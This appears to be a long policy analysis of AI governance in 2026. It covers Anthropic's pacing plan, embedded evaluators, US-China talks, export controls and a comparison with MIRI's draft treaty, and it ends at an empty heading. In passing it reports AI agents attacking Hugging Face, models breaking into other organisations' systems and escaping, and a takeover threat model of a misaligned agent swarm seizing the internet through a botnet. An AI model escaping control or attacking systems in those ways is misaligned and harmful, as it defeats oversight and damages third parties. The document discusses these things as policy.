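In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those tests. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models. It did not argue that foreign governments should have had a say. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while a customer filed the lawsuit.

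This is consistent with Amodei's proposal for a regulator like the FAA, which would have given Anthropic most of what it lacked in June, such as published criteria and protection against political favouritism. It would do much less for Canada, because an American regulator could follow a perfect procedure and still cut off every foreign hospital. In aviation, by contrast, each country decides what may fly in its own airspace. China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 before the FAA did, and a European regulator could have let it fly when the Americans would not. Foreign regulators can ban a model that runs on an American company's servers, but they can't keep it running if the US cuts off access.

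The order also exposed a problem with Amodei's proposed coalition, in which each member keeps full authority over its own affairs. The US government used that authority, and its allies lost access along with its rivals.

Speed explains why Lutnick consulted nobody abroad on 12 June, but not why allies had no formal role in the next 18 days, when Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but nothing obliged Washington to ask for its opinion. Even a modest international body, with a duty to notify members and hear their technical evidence, would have given the British a way to submit theirs. It could not have overruled the United States, which might have ignored it. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other American agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and that the law did not require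 them to (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic did not ask for a global AI body after the restriction. When the models returned, it hoped its work with Washington and the other companies would offer "the beginnings of a template" for global coordination. It again called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. But its four new commitments were only to the US government, and as of 30 June it was still waiting for Washington's agreement to restore Mythos 5 for partners abroad.

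## The 2026 plan to slow AI and coordinate with China

Anthropic's commitments after the June restriction were to Washington alone. But that same month, in the paper *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic also argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, an option no single government could provide.

Amodei had called a halt "fundamentally untenable" in January, but asking for the option to slow down is a much weaker request. Governments that want that option have to work out in advance what they would slow and how they would check on each other, without promising to slow anything. Preparing early also addresses a weakness in his 2025 position, which expected rivals to cooperate only after strong evidence of danger had appeared.

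In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies similarly asked the US government in an open letter to back an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The signatories claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to pace development was a good response. IFP found real evidence for the first claim but thought the other two rested mostly on qualitative arguments.

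Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the letter, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Both companies had paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems that summer, but they largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

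The argument became public on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Four days later, Amodei published a plan to slow AI. According to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis did so the same day. Mok doubted that safety was the only motive, since all of them had a lot of money and political influence at stake.

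### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. He thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The evidence was mixed when he wrote this. IFP reported that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had found no speed-up as of August. Later evidence supported Amodei more. In November the evaluator METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas IFP had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months. But faster progress doesn't show how much of the work of building new models AI is doing.

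His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he wrote, nobody could have said how to use the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

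This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about government. Regulators and diplomats could have used extra time in 2023 to develop the tests and inspections that the world still lacked in 2026.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to host embedded evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development, and Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for its competitors.

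Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks this comparison undermines the proposal. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are required by the government and backed by large fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed. Pay would add to the problem. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would probably apply for one eventually. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

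Amodei agrees with much of this. In September he asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for federal legislation. Until Congress acts, California's SB 53 may help a little. If Anthropic wrote its evaluators' access into its published framework, the state could fine it for shutting them out, but Anthropic could also rewrite the framework. Karpf is right that the first step is weak on its own, but an evaluator who resigned and explained why could still badly damage a company.

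### Coordination among democracies

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to train models more slowly could look like one. Congress could solve the problem by exempting such agreements or by imposing the limit itself.

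Amodei also said that any slowdown by the democracies should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, as quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He thought Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than that.

Suppose the American lead is eight months and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in eight months. If they go at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so China catches up in 16 months. At three-quarters speed, it takes 32 months. The companies can spread the delay out in any of these ways, but it always totals eight months.

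Export controls matter a great deal to the plan because Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety research, and Anthropic expected in its May paper that a lead that long would come only with tighter controls. The democracies could therefore provide the time by themselves only if the controls worked very well and the companies spent almost the whole lead on safety.

The democracies may be able to delay for longer than their lead, because China's speed depends partly on America's. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models, as Anthropic says, they would also slow down when they had no better models to copy. The extra time would shrink as Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

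### What China might agree to

The third step is for the United States and other democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". In his summary of this step, Amodei mentioned governments and the difficulty of verifying compliance, but no standing body. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

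In a CBS interview after the essay, he said the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, since "even the Chinese don't want that". He had made the same exception to his scepticism in January. Such a treaty would be valuable, but it wouldn't slow AI down.

The Center for American Progress suggested five results for talks planned for that month:

- An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
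- A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require the two countries to slow down.
- A working group, with the date of its next meeting already fixed.
- A joint commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI.
- A statement by Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on the danger of losing control.

Defining a genuine threat would probably be the hardest part. The phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to distinguish genuine threats from mere technological competition. A model that helps terrorists make a virus is clearly a threat and one that makes factories more efficient is clearly competition, but automated AI research, which Amodei most wants to slow, is both.

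IFP proposes that governments avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance on thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to be dangerous. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI capabilities. Governments could agree on a threshold even if they disagreed about whether anyone would ever reach it. Under IFP's version, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

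### How anyone would check

Verification would be easiest for models that Chinese companies release openly. Almost all of China's models are open, so American researchers can download and test them without asking permission. Chinese researchers can't do the same with Claude, because Anthropic keeps its weights private. Neither country can examine the other's unreleased models, even though OpenAI's escape involved an unreleased model and automated research happens inside companies.

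A limit on the pace of research would be much harder to check. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and give some idea of its power use, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. IFP wants the US government's AI testing centre and the industry to develop verification technology together, try it on test hardware and build one fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration. It also wants American intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other side's help. Until the verification technology exists, an agreement on pacing would depend heavily on spying.

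Embedded evaluators could see what satellites miss, but it is unclear who would employ them if the arrangement extended to China. Beijing seems very unlikely to admit METR to DeepSeek, and Washington seems very unlikely to let a Chinese team work inside Anthropic. Each country could use its own evaluators and share their findings, but each would then have to trust evaluators who answered to the other government.

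The two governments might find it easier to accept mutual scrutiny if their own companies already faced it. The CCTV post argued that the United States should investigate companies like Anthropic and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress thought America had already mostly met this condition, partly because Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. That is generous, since one state's law that doesn't take full effect for more than a year is weak evidence to offer a sceptical negotiator. Amodei's first step would help, especially if Congress made it compulsory.

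### From Geneva to the hotline

The two governments had already held talks in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and now Anthropic's head of national security, co-led a team of American technical experts. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

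MacCarthy and Schonander think Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was the turning point for restarting the talks. Anthropic gave no Chinese institutions early access to the model, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for it. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue was meant to set up best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

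Bessent's plan did not include slowing down. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause." Reuters, as cited by the Center for American Progress, reported that the US side wanted to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks by AI and had suggested asking companies in both countries to police themselves.

Later that month, when Xi visited the United States, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. In November Amodei applauded this and the encouragement of further cooperation. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might suspect its government. A quick call could prevent retaliation without requiring either country to slow down or admit inspectors.

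A hotline helps only if the other side answers and the caller knows what happened. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. No federal law yet requires AI companies to report incidents such as escapes or attacks by their models, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to California, so the Chinese might be the ones to tell Washington about an escape.

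On 29 September, soon after the visit, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Amodei wrote that the Accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

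The Accord therefore moves the industry some way towards Amodei's first step. It does less for the second, because its signatories are American companies and an outside auditor does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

### Asking for cooperation while widening the lead

In the same September essay, Amodei repeated Anthropic's requests for tighter limits on chips, chip-making machines, smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. He wrote that if the government and companies did this well, they would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

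The Global Times collected objections from three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation on pacing while restricting its chips, computing power and models to get further ahead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from China's cheap open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said describing AI as decisive for national security turned an AI company into "strategic infrastructure", which raised its valuation and made it harder for others to compete.

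China's commerce ministry made a broader accusation. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But the Global Times, which Stan cites, dates the remarks to a few days before the essay and describes them as a response to American complaints about distillation, so the ministry was probably objecting to American policy in general.

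Distrust of Anthropic among Chinese engineers may matter more in the long run, since some of them would have to carry out any agreement. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent but reports overwhelming support for the post in Chinese technology forums. She says political analysts in Beijing tend to explain American executives by their balance sheets and miss how sincerely those executives hold their beliefs. If she is right, Amodei would do little to reassure them by insisting that he means what he writes about democracy.

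His language may also be a problem at home. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study concerned voters, not leaders, but American leaders need votes to ratify a treaty.

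Alex Shultz, who writes a technology industry newsletter, objects to Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He says Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned, and that the American escapes show American companies were not as careful as Amodei claims. The first objection is partly right, because in July Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", though Chinese developers publish few safety tests. The second is stronger, since the worst known incident was American.

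### Amodei's answers

Amodei mainly answers with his old argument about "breathing room", that a lead makes slowing down possible. He also agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. On this view, export controls and the slowdown are parts of one plan, and China's cooperation would be a welcome addition.

This explains why Americans might accept the plan, but gives China less reason to. If Beijing refuses to cooperate, the democracies would still slow down under Amodei's second step, by up to the length of their lead, and China could catch up by waiting. If Beijing agrees to slow down equally, it stays behind, and the export controls may leave it further behind each year. A government concerned only with the competition would refuse. Amodei could reply that tight controls would make waiting less attractive, and that the democracies don't have to use up their whole lead.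 Both replies depend on tighter controls than there have been so far.

China might still slow down if it feared AI itself. In a post on X on 6 December, Amodei suggested that China would limit its AI development because AI threatened the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the party has suppressed every political threat to its power, and that a rogue AI causing chaos across the country would be another such threat.

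But the Center also thinks the party probably believes that its own companies are under control and that the most likely source of a runaway model is an American company in a hurry. That belief gives Beijing a reason to want American restraint and to answer the hotline, but little reason to restrain DeepSeek. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that Washington show the Chinese what it has observed and what it is doing about it. The Hugging Face attack is the most vivid evidence available, and a detailed briefing on it might persuade Chinese officials that their own models could do the same.

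### Export controls as a bargaining tool

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If fear is not enough to get a deal that binds both countries, they think Washington should be ready to threaten to restrict trade.

The first half of this argument fits the history of the Soviet Union, which refused missile limits until it had roughly caught up. The second half depends on what China would get for agreeing. A threat persuades a government only if the government expects to avoid the punishment by complying. The United States already restricts the best chips, and if it plans to do so whatever China does, those restrictions give Beijing no reason to sign. Washington would have to make a new threat or offer to relax existing restrictions. It would also have to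 expect a response, since in 2025 it shelved one extension of its controls when Beijing threatened to retaliate.

MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, would keep export controls out of the talks altogether. They would not even consider giving China better chips in return for restrictions on its open models. They want technical experts to regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and faulty code in critical infrastructure. Each government would then adopt what it found useful for its own reasons, without negotiating. They point to 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither made this conditional on the other's commitment.

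This approach needs no inspectors and little trust, and it could survive a trade dispute. It suits incident reports and safety tests, because a country benefits from a safer model even if its rival does nothing. It can't do much to slow AI development, because a government that slows its companies loses ground unless its rival does the same. Each government will therefore want a promise from the other and some way to check it. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit and say that red lines might come later, once the two countries have restored some trust.

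Amodei's position in November combined parts of both approaches. He wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This is close to the Brookings advice to keep the two subjects apart, but his third step aims at pacing, which probably requires a bargain. IFP also supports tighter controls but is more open about using them to bargain, and says a longer American lead would bring leverage as well as time. That leverage would only be useful if the United States were willing to give something up.

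### A six-week delay and a conditional pause

Anthropic took a small step on its own on 30 November. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

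The training delay won't postpone dangerous capabilities by much either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and its competitors have not stopped. This supports Amodei's argument that one company can't set the industry's pace, though it also shows that he was asking little of Anthropic.

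Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project raised a bigger objection. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's November essay implies that the right choices at home could make the risks "very small", since Amodei mentioned international coordination only sparingly. Lifland believes this would take many years of slowing down, far more than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. The democracies might nearly manage alone if a slowdown of a year or two is enough, but even the best export controls won't provide enough time if it takes ten years.

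In that essay Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed it could be built safely. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should not pause unilaterally, but could join a global pause that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low", but added that "we should try". He believed a global pause would give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

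The two statements are consistent on feasibility, since something with very low odds is close to infeasible. They differ on whether a pause would be desirable. If China paused too, his first reason for opposing a pause would no longer apply, and by December he evidently thought the extra research was worth delaying the benefits, a real change from January, when he hoped for only a slight moderation. But he still thought a more realistic expectation was a global slowdown in which democracies constrained China with security measures and export controls while China limited itself.

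Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei fears that pausing first would give China the lead. But by his own rule, a pause shorter than the lead would not do that, so the United States could stop for a month or two as an opening offer and still be ahead if Beijing refused.

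## Whether these measures can replace an international agency

If China joined a slowdown, someone would have to check that both countries were complying. Supporters of an international agency want one largely for that purpose, and none of the measures Anthropic backed between 2023 and December 2026 would create a body to do it. Those measures could still make an agency unnecessary if together they did most of what it would do.

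### What the measures have in common

All of these measures rely on existing governments. Even the coalition would act through its members' own ministries, police and courts. The United States acts first in nearly every case, and other countries follow or adjust. Most of the measures depend on control of chips. Export controls deny chips to China, the coalition shares them among friendly countries, and the pacing plan lets democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows. The state laws are an exception, because SB 53 uses compute only to decide which developers it covers.

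None of these measures is both binding and agreed with China, as a treaty with inspectors would be. Export controls are binding and target mostly China. SB 53 is also binding, but it targets companies. So do the White House Accord and the Paris declaration, which are voluntary. The hotline with Beijing depends on both governments choosing to use it. The closest to such a treaty is the ban on AI-made biological weapons that Amodei thought China might sign.

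Amodei also relies on a mechanism that needs no government, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This probably works among firms that compete for the same engineers in California, but DeepSeek has little reason to care why someone turned down OpenAI. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the standard at the "top" is still too low to justify that trade-off.

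Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts any plan that depends on the industry's restraint and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Selling shares adds investors who expect growth, though it doesn't itself make AI more dangerous.

### An agency's jobs and who would do them

The table sets the six jobs that people usually propose for an agency against the closest measures that Anthropic supports.

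| Job | Closest measures | Position in December 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Federal testing law modelled on the FAA; common rules within the coalition; Paris declaration | Paris declaration signed; the others are proposals | Large: nobody could settle a dispute between countries, and neither Washington nor Beijing signed in Paris |
| Inspecting | Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic by its own choice; five other companies have promised outside auditors | Large: companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and no government can inspect another's companies |
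| Verifying limits | Location tracking for exported chips | Awaiting a vote in Congress | Very large: tracking shows where a chip is but not what it computes, and there is no agreed limit to verify |
| Enforcing | Export controls; SB 53 fines; federal power to block releases | Controls and SB 53 in force; blocking power proposed | Partial: Washington can punish companies within its reach, but nobody can punish Washington |
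| Handling incidents | SB 53 reports; hotline with China | SB 53 in force; first steps taken on the hotline | Partial: SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack and creates no duty to warn other countries |
| Sharing benefits | The coalition's offer of chips and AI to members | Proposal | Partial: rivals get nothing, and the strongest members would probably decide who qualifies |

Some of these gaps could close without a new agency. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare for verification. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification together. Having several institutes use the same tests would be an improvement, though each government would still have to trust the others' findings.

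### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, has warned for about two decades that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty that fills nearly every gap in the table. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until it can be built safely, which might take decades. This halt would be much longer and stricter than any Amodei has supported, but the draft is a useful comparison because it assigns each job to somebody.

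The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Above 10^24, governments would ban them. For models that existed before the agreement, the ban on further training starts at 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. It would also need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
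- Below 10^22, a developer would need no permission.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ban's threshold of 10^24. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have stopped it, but SB 53 would not require a safety framework for it.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and either move it into a declared site or declare the site it is in. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and moving any of them would require two weeks' notice and approval. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work to check whether the owner had described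 it honestly.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a hidden cluster of that size, running at half speed, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating could therefore do some modest training without permission but could not realistically exceed the main limit.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, propose changes to the rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

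Scher and colleagues also rely on the two governments to watch each other through their own inspectors and intelligence agencies. In this respect the draft resembles the Soviet-American missile treaties more than the IAEA. It also gives China an equal seat, which answers Salib and Goldstein's objection that Beijing will not agree to stay second. But the United States would give up its lead, which is what Amodei most wants to keep.

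### Weaknesses of the draft

Scher and colleagues concede the draft's best-known weakness, which is that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. But they argue that an unregulated race would concentrate power far more, because a few people at one company might end up controlling a superintelligence.

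A second problem is that training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If 16 chips were a safe limit today, about five could do the same work in a year, and less than one in three years. The draft therefore bans research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could watch them. In the United States, however, such a ban would face a constitutional challenge. The nearest precedent is the rule that treats some nuclear knowledge as secret even when a private citizen discovers it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that rule violates free speech.

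The draft also leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. A country that withdrew would still have them and could quickly start a banned training run. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits in the meantime.

The most serious weakness has grown since publication. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of doing much to advance AI research. They warned that if governments waited until models could, they would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would be more invasive and harder to verify. Thirteen months later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main cause of its faster progress. A cap on training alone would now probably come too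 late, and inspectors would also have to find out what existing models were working on.

### A model trained outside the coalition

Suppose a company wants to train a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Its home country has joined neither Amodei's coalition nor the MIRI agreement, and Washington does not treat it as an adversary. The company gets access to 10,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of full speed, or 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Training needs 4 × 10^25 operations, so it takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The company could smuggle the chips home through a shell company or rent them in a data centre in a member country.

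SB 53 would not apply in either case, because the run uses fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if it used more, California would struggle to fine a company that did no business there.

Export controls would make the smuggling illegal, but American officials would first have to notice it. At present they depend heavily on informants, shipping records and sellers' checks. The Chip Security Act might let them locate the chips much sooner. The Commerce Department could then blacklist the company, and prosecutors could pursue the middlemen. This would make the next purchase harder, but the 10,000 chips would keep running. The rented chips never cross a border, so renting them would probably break no export rule. The remote-access provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act concern Chinese companies, so they would not help here.

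The coalition would do better with rented chips. If the host government learned what a data centre's customer was doing, it could order the data centre to end the contract. But Amodei has not proposed that data centres check what their customers train, so the host might learn of the model only when somebody used it. Other members could ask the host to act but could not force it. If the company had smuggled its chips, members could share intelligence and cut off its supplies, but they would have no right to inspect the site.

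Under the MIRI agreement, the rented run would probably never start. Inspectors would already be watching the data centre, and the company would need permission it had no chance of getting. If the run began anyway, it would pass the threshold for monitoring in about 42 minutes and the threshold for an outright ban in under three days.

The smuggled chips would be harder to deal with. If they went missing after the agreement began, the register should show a discrepancy within 90 days, before the run finished. Chips smuggled earlier might not be on any register. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Members would respond with diplomacy and then sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which might include sabotage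 or force against a country that had never signed.

The example also shows how much depends on China's role. Smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Export controls are meant to keep such chips out of the country, but under the MIRI agreement the Chinese government would have to find the smuggled chips and register them.

### Whether the measures fit together

Anthropic's domestic measures mostly fit together. A federal law that sets a minimum can coexist with SB 53, and embedded evaluators could supply evidence for both. The international measures fit together less well, because the MATCH Act would bring American export law into conflict with countries that Amodei wants in his coalition, as the June order did.

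The main objection, which Stan reports from Chinese researchers, is that Amodei wants cooperation and containment at the same time. MIRI's draft suggests that the two can be compatible. It also has export controls and denies chips to any country that doesn't join, but members can normally buy chips from one another, and any government can join by accepting the limits and the inspectors. The controls therefore give countries a reason to cooperate. Anthropic's controls would apply to China no matter how carefully Chinese companies tested their models, and China could qualify for the coalition only if it also gave up AI-powered repression.

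Amodei wrote in September that his three steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", so he could support an offer on chips before the democracies had finished organising. Without such an offer, his measures are mainly a coherent plan for keeping an American lead and using some of it to improve safety.

### Which of Amodei's risks they cover

In September Amodei named three main risks: losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He has also long feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to dominate other countries.

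Anthropic's measures do the most to address that last fear. Chip controls have kept China short of compute, and the coalition would add shared defences. An agency that included China would do less, and the MIRI agreement would give authoritarian governments some new tools to monitor their own researchers.

The measures are much weaker on loss of control outside the United States. Testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits would make American companies safer if Congress required them. A Chinese or Emirati developer would face a shortage of chips but none of these rules at home. If Tegmark is right that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, an accident in either country would be as dangerous as one in California. A single openly released model may be enough for misuse, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The MIRI agreement could not recall such models either,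 though it would stop developers from making much stronger ones.

Neither approach is well suited to economic disruption. Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate their economic support, but an inspectorate would have no particular expertise in unemployment insurance.

People who mostly fear the Chinese government have good reason to prefer the coalition, while people who mostly fear losing control of AI need rules that apply to every serious developer. Amodei has moved towards the second group since January 2026. His warnings about runaway AI research are now among the better arguments for an international body that includes China.

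### Whether they would come sooner

Speed is the best argument for Anthropic's approach. The IAEA opened four years after Eisenhower proposed it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons followed nine years of on-and-off negotiation. Amodei worries about what a swarm of AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months. On that timescale, it matters a great deal that one legislature can pass a law by itself. SB 53 became law a year after Newsom vetoed its predecessor, and the US government can change an export rule in a day.

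Only the measures that need no one else's consent have this advantage. Amodei first proposed the entente in October 2024, and more than two years later nobody has set up a coalition with the tasks he gave it. Pacing is even further from being put into practice. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, lists what it would require. Companies would have to agree on what "paced" research means, for example whether to limit what models can do or how much compute goes into building new ones. They would then need a way to check compliance. Governments would have to allow the agreement, bind any company that refused, and eventually extend it to other countries.

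In September, Leicht thought Trump was uninterested and Congress was unlikely to act in time, and warned that if even one major developer defected, the risk would be almost as great. China's foreign ministry had dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", though Singer thought Beijing might change its mind once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A global slowdown faces the same obstacles as an agency, because both need cooperation from Washington and Beijing and a reliable way to verify what chips are doing.

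Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure remote monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they saw little sign of progress. That work has to start early whether a treaty or a looser arrangement eventually uses it. They also propose reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US-China hotline would fit well among these, so the first steps towards an agency and towards Amodei's alternative are nearly the same.

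### The case for including every country

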